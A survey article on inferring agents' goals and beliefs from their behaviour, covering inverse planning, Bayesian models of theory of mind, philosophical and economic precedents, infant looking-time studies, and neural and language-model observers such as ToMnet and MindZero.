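# Inferring agents' goals and beliefs from their behaviour: inverse planning, inverse reinforcement learning and attribution to groups

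## The problem of explaining behaviour by goals and beliefs

Inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its behaviour means working backwards from what it did to what it wanted and believed. People routinely explain and predict what others do by attributing mental states to them, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Two bodies of research turn this inference into a calculation. Inverse planning, from cognitive science, infers the goals and beliefs that would have led a planner to act as the agent did. Inverse reinforcement learning, from machine learning, computes a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. A reward function assigns numbers to states or steps to represent what the agent wants. The agent may be a person, an animal, a computer program or, more controversially, a group.

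*Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, begins with a woman walking down the street who suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may want to catch a train and have just noticed that the station is behind her, or she may want her wallet and believe that she left it in a shop. She may also want to avoid someone and believe, perhaps wrongly, that he is the man coming towards her. Each explanation pairs a goal with a belief, and neither explains much alone. For example, wanting her wallet would not make her turn round if she believed it was in her pocket.

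The observer also doesn't know how the runner gets from her goal and beliefs to an action. An agent's planner is the procedure, good or bad, that it uses to do this. Two people with the same goal and beliefs can act differently because one thinks ahead and the other doesn't, and a sudden turn may just be erratic. The observer sees the street and the running, and has to guess the goal, the beliefs and the planner together.

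### A decision problem on nine squares

To make the guess precise, the observer needs a model of how goals and beliefs produce actions. The usual one is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Suppose the woman's neighbourhood is a three-by-three grid. She stands in the middle of the bottom row. A café is in the top right corner and a bakery is in the top left.

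The states are the nine squares, and the actions are a step north, south, east or west. The transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) give the chance of landing in square s′ after action a in square s. Here every step succeeds, except that a step off the edge leaves her where she was. If she wants coffee, the reward function gives 10 for entering the café's square, which ends the walk, and 0 for any other step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. Here γ = 0.9.

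Not every model discounts future rewards. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, which set out the best-known model of this kind, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give every move a small negative reward until the agent reaches its goal, which also makes the shortest route the best one. They point out that an MDP can describe much more than a maze. In golf, the state includes the ball's position and the stroke number, an action is a choice of club and shot, the transition probabilities describe where the ball might land, and each shot has a reward of −1.

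A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To get from rewards to a policy, the model first computes the value Q(s,a) of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there (zero once the walk has ended). For the woman who wants coffee, a step north or east leaves her two steps from the café, so its value is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. A step south leaves her where she is, three steps away, and has a value of 7.29. A step west leaves her four steps away and has a value of 6.56.

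A perfect planner would never step west. Real people do, because they are distracted, or like the look of the other pavement. The standard way to allow for this is the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action.

| First step | Q if she wants coffee | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
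|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8.10 | 25% | 37.6% | 49.6% |
| East | 8.10 | 25% | 37.6% | 49.6% |
| South | 7.29 | 25% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| West | 6.56 | 25% | 8.1% | 0.02% |

At β = 0 she moves at random, whatever her goal. In the limit as β goes to infinity, she always takes a best action, splitting evenly between ties. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β gives the same policy.

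So far the model runs forwards. Bayes' rule runs it backwards:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1 gives the posterior.

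Suppose the observer takes β to be 1, thinks coffee and bread equally likely, and knows that the woman knows where both shops are. She steps east. A woman who wants coffee does this 37.6% of the time and a woman who wants bread only 8.1% of the time, so the posterior probability of coffee is 82%. If she then turns north, it rises to 87%. If she had gone north first, the probabilities would not have changed, because that step is equally good for both errands. The posterior also depends on the prior. If she buys bread four days out of five, the same first step east raises the probability of coffee only from 20% to 54%.

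β determines how much the observer can infer from a single step. At β = 0, the observer learns nothing from it. At β = 5, one step east makes coffee more than 99.9% likely. With an infinite β, the observer rules out bread after that step, and no later evidence can reverse this, even if she was only stepping round a puddle. One reason to use a finite β is to avoid this error.

Now suppose the observer doesn't know what she believes, and there is a rumour that the two shops have swapped premises. A woman who wants bread and believes the rumour has the same Q-values on every square as a woman who wants coffee and doesn't believe it. Each step is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the prior until she arrives or passes something that could change her mind. To distinguish the hypotheses, the observer needs a different kind of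 evidence, such as what she could have seen on the way or what she does when she finds the wrong shop.

### Philosophers, economists and infants

Philosophers came to this problem through language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts how W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who must decipher a completely unknown language by watching its speakers and their surroundings, and how his student Donald Davidson developed the scenario into what he called radical interpretation. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) describes a difficulty that also applies to explaining action. The interpreter cannot start with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, and so has to work out meanings and beliefs at the same time. Davidson looked to decision theory for a model of how to do this.

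Lewis (1974) widened the task in *Radical Interpretation*. He asked what fixes the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl, and the meanings of his words, if we know every physical fact about him but nothing about his mind. Two of Lewis's six constraints concern action in general. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter credits Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires that we would have had with his evidence and training. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he did. Ideally, his action should have the highest expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) of all those open to him. In terms of the grid, Charity corresponds to a prior and Rationalization to a likelihood with a very high β.

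Lewis conceded that some indeterminacy is unavoidable, for instance in the confused desires of a compulsive thief, where every interpretation fits imperfectly. But he refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* challenges this view by examining Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, on which Lewis and Davidson both relied. In that theory, an agent's preferences fix only the products of probability and utility. The same choices can fit both an agent who gives one sentence a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and an agent who reverses those probabilities. Leonard Savage's rival theory does yield unique probabilities, but it requires preferences among impossible acts, such as one with the same outcome whether a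 meteorite wipes out humanity or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

This is a serious objection to the claim that physical facts plus a few principles *entail* one interpretation. It is less serious for someone who only wants to assign probabilities to interpretations, but that person then has to explain where the priors come from.

Daniel Dennett was more interested in whether interpretation works than in what makes one interpretation the right one. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how to play against a chess computer. One could predict its moves from its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but neither is practical with a good machine. The remaining option is to ask which move would be most rational given the rules and aims of chess and the information the machine has. This is the intentional stance, in which one treats the thing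 as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Inverse planning reverses this reasoning by inferring an agent's beliefs and goals from its actions.

The stance can seem too easy to take. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considers attributing to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire, above all, to stay there. This always correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replies that the attribution adds no predictive power, since we already knew that the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

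Economists met the same triviality in their own data. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to free economics of unobservable utility and work from choices alone, an approach now known as revealed preference. But Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that any record of purchases fits a consumer with a constant utility function, who is indifferent between everything. Choices can test the theory only if the economist assumes more, typically that the consumer prefers more goods to less. Then someone who buys basket A when basket B was cheaper reveals a preference for A, and must not later buy B when A was cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this assumption rules out only such cycles, of any length. If a finite set of purchases contains none, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase,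 and Afriat showed how to construct it. Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson's programme began by trying to eliminate utility and ended up with tools for deriving utility functions from choices.

The programme mostly left beliefs out by assuming that consumers know what they are buying. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam prefers wasabi will be bad at predicting what Sam eats next.

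Infants seem to make a simple version of this inference before they can talk. In experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, which Baker and colleagues describe, one group of infants repeatedly watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object, always by something close to the shortest path. A second group saw the same curved jump with nothing in the way. Both groups then saw the circle take either the old curved path or a new straight one, with the obstacle moved aside. The first group looked longer at the curved path, a standard sign of surprise in infant research, even though they had seen that movement before. The second group looked equally at both. The first group apparently expected the circle to keep reaching its goal efficiently, while the second had seen no efficient action to learn from.

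In a later experiment, infants watched an adult light up a box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands had been free, most infants copied her method a week later. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only a few did, and the others used their hands. Using her forehead makes sense if her hands are busy, but if they are free, it looks like part of her aim.

Gergely and Csibra proposed that infants explain behaviour with a "teleological stance", which requires no idea of belief. It links only the environment, the goal and the action, by assuming that agents act efficiently, so an infant who knows two of them can infer the third. Baker and colleagues object that this account treats the inference as nearly logical deduction, although the evidence is too ambiguous for that and confidence ought to come in degrees. They instead combined planning, the Boltzmann rule and Bayes'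 rule. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already posed the engineers' version of the problem in 2000, which is how to recover a reward function from a policy or from recorded behaviour.

### An inner state or a description that predicts

Suppose the calculation comes out at 99% for coffee. What is it 99% likely *that*?

On one reading, a goal is a real state inside the agent that helps cause its behaviour. Dennett compares this view to one on which having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which outsiders make more or less educated guesses. Its best-known defender is Jerry Fodor. In a review, Dennett (1988) summarises Fodor as holding that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". On the other reading, attributing a goal means giving a description that predicts behaviour, and an attribution is correct if it belongs to the best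 such description. Economists who hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices take an austere version of this second view. Beck objects that a pattern in choices cannot cause those choices, so "she ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" would mean that she chose it because she chose it.

Dennett once called his account "instrumentalism" but, according to Stich in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, came to think the label a tactical error. His considered view is that the patterns are objective, even though only the intentional stance reveals them. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, they have missed something real about the world. He also thinks a system's predictability constrains what is inside it.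 A thermostat's one "belief" could just as well be about the water in a tank if someone wired it to one, but a system with many senses and many ways of acting fits so few other situations that its states are about the particular room it is in and that room's heat.

The two readings agree in most everyday cases. The woman who wants coffee and the woman who wants bread and believes the rumour take the same steps, but their behaviour would differ at the shop door. The readings disagree when two attributions would predict behaviour equally well in every situation. A realist like Fodor says that one of them may still be true, while Dennett allows that there may be no fact about which is right.

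They also differ over how to use evidence from inside the agent. If goals are inner states, this evidence can overrule the best behavioural description, whereas if goals are patterns in behaviour, it can only help to predict what the agent would do in situations nobody has yet observed. Internal evidence is hard to get from people but easier to get from AI systems. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) use both behavioural and internal evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They compare a language model's moves on a grid with the optimal policy, and decode from its internal activations a rough map of where it is and where the goal lies.

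## Inferring a goal by inverting a model of planning

The simplest inverse-planning problem leaves beliefs out. The observer assumes that the agent can see its surroundings and knows how its actions work, so that only the goal is unknown. The calculation then has four steps:

1. List the candidate goals and give each one a prior probability.
2. For each goal, solve the agent's planning problem, which gives the value of every action on every square.
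3. Turn those values into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule, and multiply together the probabilities of the steps that the agent took. The product is the likelihood of that goal.
4. Multiply each likelihood by its prior and rescale.

Suppose a walker stands on a straight path midway between A and B, each three steps away. Each step costs 1, and he must step towards one or the other. If he wants A, a step towards it leaves two more, for a total cost of 3, and a step towards B leaves four more, for a total of 5. The values of the two actions are −3 and −5, so the Boltzmann rule makes a step towards A exp(2β) times as likely as a step towards B. If he wants B, the values swap. Seeing him take one step towards A therefore multiplies the odds that he wants A rather than B by exp(2β).

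With even priors, the probability of A is 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two if β = 1, but only 0.60 and 0.69 if β = 0.2.

A step back divides the odds by the same factor, so only the net distance matters. If the walker takes two steps towards A and then two towards B, he is back in the middle and the calculation returns to 0.50, but most people watching would say that he now wants B. The observer can reach that answer by allowing for a change of mind. In the table below, the "goal can change" column assumes a 25% chance after every step that the walker picks his goal afresh, possibly the same one. The last column uses only the latest step. All three calculations use β = 1.

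| Step | Probability of A if the goal is fixed | If the goal can change | From the last step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, towards A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2, towards A | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 3, towards B | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 4, towards B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The walker may also have wanted B all along, but had a letter to post on the way. A subgoal like this can explain any detour, so an observer could invent one for every small deviation. Bayes' rule makes this less likely, because the walker might have stopped at many places and each gets only a small share of the prior. Suppose a postbox two steps towards A has a prior of 1%. Two steps in that direction are about 55 times as likely if he means to stop there as if he is going straight to B. One such detour raises the probability of the stop to 36%, and the same detour on another day raises it to 97%.

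### Aliens in mazes

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker and colleagues tested which of these calculations best matches people's judgments. They showed 16 people from the MIT subject pool animations of what they described as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three lettered goals on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. The animation paused partway, and the participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it.

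In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier, marked point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete trips to a single visible goal. After each trip, they rated which of two routes the same alien was more likely to take from a new starting place.

The researchers compared three inverse-planning models: one with a fixed goal, one with a goal that could change, and one that allowed a single subgoal. They also tested a simple heuristic, which assumes that the alien's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. This heuristic is mathematically the same as the changing-goal model with a new goal drawn after every step. The table shows how well each one correlates with people's average judgments, using cross-validation so that an extra adjustable parameter doesn't by itself improve a model's result.

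| What people judged | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| The route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The correlation of 0.97 is weaker support for inverse planning than it seems, because the heuristic, which involves no planning, reached 0.96. All four calculations gave similar answers on most of the displays.

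The better evidence comes from a small set of displays in which the wall had a gap. In some of these, the alien went round the wall anyway, and its next steps suited A and B equally well. A and B were therefore about equally likely under the heuristic. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. If the alien then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, while A was still more likely under the fixed-goal model. Only the changing-goal model matched both responses.

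The heuristic does worse in the third experiment. After seeing large detours, people expected another from the new starting place, and they expected it more strongly if several trips from different starting points had passed through the same square. The subgoal model reproduced both effects. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model explained each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted that more would occur at random.

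The model that best matches people's judgments changes between experiments, which is a little awkward. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer what *kind* of goal the aliens have, as well as which goal. They calculated how probable each experiment's full set of paths was under each model, and the model that made the paths most probable was also the one that best matched people's judgments. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after finding that the best model changed, so it needs a separate test.

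The instructions also made the participants' task easier by telling them that the moving dots were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, that the dots were heading for the letters. Someone watching a stranger in the street, by contrast, has to come up with candidate goals before comparing them.

### Separating what a goal is worth from what it costs

In the first two experiments, an alien's goal could only be A, B or C, and the models assigned every alien the same cost per step. This leaves out much of what people infer from behaviour. Someone who walks past the nearest café to reach a better one reveals something about how much she likes its coffee and how little she minds walking.

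Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people see one another as intuitive utility maximisers from a young age. An agent's utility is the reward of the state it reaches minus the cost of the action that gets it there:

U(A,S) = R(S) − C(A)

The observer then infers rewards and costs together from the action:

P(R,C|A) ∝ P(A|R,C) × P(R,C)

This is the same inversion as before, with a richer set of hypotheses. Inferring rewards and costs separately helps predict what an agent will do when the situation changes. If a man never visits the café on the third floor, he may dislike the coffee or have a bad knee. If the building then gets a lift, he is likely to start visiting only if his knee was the reason.

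A choice that looks inconsistent can also be informative. Suppose someone takes a cracker when a cracker and a cookie are equally far away, but takes the cookie when it is closer. Five-year-olds who watch this conclude that she prefers crackers, but not enough to go to much extra trouble for one. For more complex scenes, *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* reports that a model that infers both costs and rewards fits people's judgments better than simple goal inference.

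### What infants expect

The early infant experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues did not settle whether infants think about cost, because a simple rule, such as "agents go straight to things when nothing is in the way", would also explain why infants looked longer at a needless jump. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, avoided this problem by comparing two curved paths. Twenty infants watched a red ball with a face adjust its jump to clear barriers of several heights. Then a much lower barrier appeared, and the ball either hopped just over it or leapt as high as before. The infants looked at the high leap for an average of 16.2 seconds and at the hop for 11.4 seconds, even though the leap was the more familiar movement.

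Another 20 infants saw the same jumps with the barriers beyond the goal, where they blocked nothing. These infants looked about equally at high and low jumps, so height and speed alone did not explain the first result.

In the third and most informative experiment, twenty infants first watched the ball make pointless leaps, then saw it face a real barrier for the first time. They too looked longer at the high leap, for 12.5 seconds against 10.2. In the older studies, infants seemed to have no expectations of an agent that had never acted efficiently. Here they expected efficiency as soon as there was an obstacle, which suggests that they already assumed agents act efficiently. However, they may have been tracking only the length of the path, not the effort of the jump.

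Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, repeated the first of these experiments over video calls with 27 infants. The infants looked for 19.7 seconds at the high leap and 14.1 seconds at the low one. Liu was on the team, so this was not an independent replication. The infants were 6 to 13 months old and averaged over 10 months, so the result provides little evidence about six-month-olds.

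Expecting efficiency requires only an idea of cost. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants also infer reward from cost. They showed infants a character who jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. For the other target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The first target's reward therefore exceeds the cost of a low jump but not a medium one, while the second's exceeds the cost of a medium jump but not a high one. An observer who draws this inference should expect the character to choose the second target when both are equally easy to reach.

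Ten-month-olds looked longer when it chose the other one. The researchers then replaced the barriers with ramps, and later with gaps in the floor, so that no single feature, such as height or distance, could explain all the results.

| What the character had to cross | Infants | Looking time when it chose the less valued target | Looking time when it chose the more valued target |
|---|---|---|---|
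| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The character approached and refused each target equally often, so infants could not have just counted its choices. Liu and colleagues also compared several computational models and found that only one with abstract variables for both cost and reward accounted for these results and earlier ones. They left open whether infants consider costs other than physical effort. *Dangerous Ground* has since reported evidence that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

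Later work makes it less clear that infants have the whole calculus. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020), in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What’s Best?*, showed 24 ten-month-olds a character that always chose, say, a banana over a strawberry. They then offered the character a choice between one banana and three. Infants who assumed that more is better should have looked longer when it took one, but if anything, the infants in the study looked longer when it took three.

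The same researchers placed identical bananas behind a low wall and a high wall. Results from a first group of 24 infants were inconclusive, and a second group, who saw the displays without sound, showed no reliable preference for looking at either choice. One possible explanation is that infants who saw the character jump the high wall decided that the banana behind it was better. This fits the naive utility calculus, in which making more effort to get something is evidence of valuing it more. But either result would then fit the calculus, so this kind of experiment is a weaker test of it.

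Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, reduced this problem by freezing the video before the character committed to a choice and tracking where 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months looked. When there was a ball behind each of two doors, infants spent 61% of their looking time for the two options on the nearer one, clearly more than half. When the balls were removed, they spent 54% on the nearer door. However, a direct comparison gave no evidence that the two conditions differed, so the data only weakly support the conclusion that infants expected the choice that took less effort. Some of the effect may come from infants looking at whatever is closest to the character.

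The evidence is more consistent when there is only one goal. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent took the less efficient of two ways to reach the same goal (10.3 seconds against 8.1). Schlingloff and colleagues suggest that infants can compare different means to one goal before they can compare the utilities of different goals. This explanation fits most of these results, including the failures, but it would mean the full utility calculus develops gradually.

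### Too many plans

Even adults may not have the time or memory for full inverse planning, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate goal. In the third maze experiment, the subgoal model allowed the final goal and the subgoal to each be any square on a 17-by-8 grid, which gives roughly 18,000 combinations to score. A second subgoal would raise that to about 2.5 million, and uncertainty about what the agent believes makes each planning problem much harder.

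Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, studied how people infer an agent's goal from several possible goals when there are many ways to reach each one. In their task, an agent moves around a grid collecting coloured parts to build a product. The grid has several copies of each part, so the agent can build the same product by many routes. They showed 47 adults in Japan part of the agent's path and asked them to rate four possible products, in nine tasks of varying complexity.

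Full inverse planning adds up the probabilities of the observed actions a over every plan p that would achieve goal g:

P(a|g) ∝ Σ P(a|p) P(p|g)

Nakahashi and Yamada's alternative replaces P(a|p) with P(p|a), the probability that the observer would predict plan p after seeing the actions. They call the resulting preference for easily predicted plans the plan predictability bias. In practice, it favours plans that the agent could finish with little further effort from its current position. An observer with this bias gives too little weight to the fact that an agent with the goal of such a plan would probably have started differently.

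This model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for full inverse planning. Full inverse planning also fit the ratings less well when more parts were still to be collected, as one would expect if people cannot keep track of all the remaining routes. The predictability model's fit did not decline in this way.

The researchers deliberately chose layouts on which the two models disagreed, and they tested only one kind of task, so the 0.77 does not estimate how well full inverse planning does in general. They concede that their formula is odd as a description of how agents act, because it makes the plan depend on the actions. It is better read as a description of the observer's shortcut.

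The result fits surprisingly well with the maze experiments. People watching the aliens took account of the route the aliens didn't take, but they had only one gap in the wall to consider. People seem to lose this ability when there are dozens of alternatives.

### Matching answers and matching computations

The correlations alone cannot show whether people carry out this calculation or only give answers that agree with it. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, describe the framework as a "rational analysis", which works out the best answer given the observer's information and compares it with the answers people give. Such a theory need not explain how people reach their answers. A person could match the model by solving planning problems, by remembering similar cases, or by using a rule of thumb that works in most mazes. The last-step heuristic, for example,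 is a rule of thumb that matches some of people's answers.

Averaging makes the difficulty worse. Suppose that 88 out of 100 observers are certain that the walker wants A and the other 12 are certain that he wants B. On average they give A a probability of 0.88, which matches the posterior for β = 1, although none of them has calculated a probability. The participants in the maze experiments gave graded ratings, so they were not all making all-or-nothing judgments, but averaged ratings can still look more Bayesian than individual ones. In Nakahashi and Yamada's data, full inverse planning had a correlation of 0.77 with the averaged ratings but only 0.51 with a typical individual's. Most individuals showed the predictability bias, but a few fitted full inverse planning better.

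The infant experiments support even weaker conclusions about process. A longer look shows which of two events an infant found more surprising, but not how probable the infant thought either one was. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that infants have a mental model of how agents plan and a procedure for inverting it. They varied the scenery, which makes it unlikely that the infants were following a rule about any one visible feature. But the data would also fit infants who had simply learned that creatures take more trouble over things they like.

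Systematic errors are more useful for identifying the process, because different shortcuts produce errors in different cases. For example, the decline in fit as the number of remaining plans grows counts against an exhaustive search over plans but is consistent with a partial one.

If people do invert a planner, they may be using their own planning process rather than a theory of how other people plan. They would put themselves in the agent's place and consider how they would plan, which psychologists call simulation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their models fit either account. They propose measuring how observers plan their own routes and checking whether inverting those plans predicts how the same observers interpret others. If people simulate, someone who habitually overlooks a short cut should also draw no conclusion when another person doesn't take it.

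## Inferring beliefs together with goals

The aliens in the maze experiments could see every wall and every goal, but most agents see only part of what matters to them and act on what they believe about the rest. An observer therefore has to model what the agent saw, how that changed its beliefs, and how it used those beliefs to plan.

The usual tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends the MDP with a set of possible observations and an observation function P(o|s), the probability of observing o in state s. The agent has no direct access to the state, so it has a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state, and it revises b after each observation. For example, if someone thinks a glass is equally likely to be in any of three cupboards and finds the first one empty, they then give each of the other two a probability of one half. The agent chooses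 actions by their expected value under b, so a detour just to look at something can be worthwhile if it may change what the agent does next.

Inverting this model gives a joint posterior for the goal g and the agent's whole history of beliefs and observations:

P(g, b, o | s, a) ∝ P(g) P(b₀) ∏ₜ P(oₜ|sₜ) P(bₜ|bₜ₋₁,oₜ) P(aₜ|bₜ,g)

- P(g) and P(b₀) are the priors for the goal and for what the agent believed at the start.
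- P(oₜ|sₜ) is the chance that the agent saw oₜ from where it stood, which depends on walls and sight lines.
- P(bₜ|bₜ₋₁,oₜ) describes how the observation changed its belief. If the agent follows Bayes' rule exactly, only one new belief is possible.
- P(aₜ|bₜ,g) is the Boltzmann rule again, with values that depend on the agent's belief instead of the true state.

The observer sums the posterior over all possible beliefs and observations to get the probability of a goal alone. The goal and beliefs have to be inferred together because the last factor contains both.

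### The student and the food trucks

The best-known test of this model is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017). A student goes out for lunch on a campus where three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it there, although the Mexican truck never appears.

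A simplified version shows how the calculation reaches the same answer. Suppose the student's favourite food is worth 10 to him, his second choice 6 and his last choice 2. Walking to the corner subtracts 2 from the total, and walking back subtracts another 2. Before setting off, he thinks one possibility for the far space (Mexican, Lebanese or nothing) is 80% likely and the other two are 10% likely each. The observer treats all six preference orders and all three possible beliefs as equally likely, and sets β to 1.

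| | At the start | After he passes the Korean truck | After he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Korean best | 33% | 2% | 13% |
| Likes Lebanese best | 33% | 49% | 0.3% |
| Likes Mexican best | 33% | 49% | 87% |
| Expected the Mexican truck | 33% | 48% | 83% |
| Expected the Lebanese truck | 33% | 48% | 9% |
| Expected an empty space | 33% | 5% | 8% |

He walked past the Korean truck, which suggests that he hoped for something better but doesn't show what it was. He then turned back from the Lebanese truck, so by far the most likely possibility is that he hoped for Mexican food.

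An observer who assumes that the student knew about the Lebanese truck all along badly misjudges his preferences. On that assumption, the walk has less than a 2% chance under any order of preferences. The observer concludes that the student probably likes Korean food best (63%) and attributes the trip to the corner to random error.

The study used 78 scenes of this kind. Viewers rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far space. The full model's inferences correlated with their average ratings at above 0.9 for desires and somewhat lower for beliefs. Beliefs are harder to infer because many paths reveal little about them. For example, a student who loves Korean food goes straight to the Korean truck whatever he thinks is in the far space.

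The researchers also tested a model that assumed the student's beliefs were true, one that ignored the effort of walking, and one that used only simple features of the student's movement. All three did worse overall than the full model. In a second experiment, viewers knew the student's order of preference but not where the food carts were, and had to infer from his path what he had seen. The full model also matched these judgments closely.

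Inferring what someone has seen is also a way to learn about the world. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 people for a treasure hunt in which a second player knew which wizard held a useful amulet. At each step, participants could pay a little to watch that player or pay more to explore for themselves. The researchers' model inferred the other player's goal, predicted what their next moves would reveal, and compared the benefit of watching with its cost. Its predictions of how long participants would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they actually watched. For instance, participants stopped watching once the other player was clearly heading for a chest that didn't require the amulet.

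### Learning to infer instead of writing the model

The food-truck model needs someone to specify the campus, the sight lines and the planner. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict agents in small grid worlds from their behaviour alone. One part of the network summarises an agent's character from its past episodes, another summarises the agent's mental state from the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action and which objects it will pick up.

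During training, ToMnet sees many agents from the same population, so it learns both what such agents are usually like and how to update its predictions about a new one. The researchers first tested this on agents that chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent strongly preferred a single action. Under Bayes' rule, seeing such an agent go left once should raise the probability that it goes left next time from 20% to 96%. In a more erratic population, the same observation should raise it only to 25%. ToMnet's predictions were close to the Bayesian answers for agents from the population it had trained on, and worse for agents from other populations.

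ToMnet also learned to account for agents' false beliefs. The classic test is the Sally-Anne story, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. An observer who understands false belief expects Sally to look in the basket. After training on agents that could see only part of the grid, ToMnet passed a version of this test. It could also learn to output an agent's beliefs explicitly, but only if it was trained on examples of what agents believed. Such examples are much easier to get from artificial agents trained to estimate where objects are than from people.

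Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, avoid the need for such examples. They train a language model that can also process images to propose several hypotheses mᵢ about a person's goals and beliefs, with a probability qᵢ for each. It receives the reward

R = Σ qᵢ log[P(actions|mᵢ) P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

For a given set of hypotheses, the reward is highest when the qᵢ are their posterior probabilities. Suppose prior times likelihood is 0.3 for one hypothesis and 0.1 for another. Putting all the probability on the first gives a reward of −1.20, while splitting it 75% to 25% gives −0.92, so the second term discourages overconfidence.

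Small models trained this way were faster and more accurate than methods that infer from scratch each time, in both grid worlds and simulated households. However, the likelihoods in the reward come from a planner or another language model, so MindZero will learn any errors in how that source predicts people will act.

### Language models as observers

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models could make these joint inferences. It has 134 videos of a simulated person searching a home for everyday objects, with text describing the scene, and 600 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that doesn't contain a cupcake. If she wants a cupcake, she probably thinks there is one inside. In another, Mary opens a cabinet containing a bag of chips and closes it again, so she is probably looking for something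 else.

GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images and text, answered 94% of questions correctly when the person's belief was true but only 13% when it was false. On questions like the one about Mary, it scored 4%. Guessing would score 50%, so its mistakes were consistent. Jin and colleagues suggest that it failed to distinguish what the person believed from what was true, and assumed that the person wanted something in the container she had just opened.

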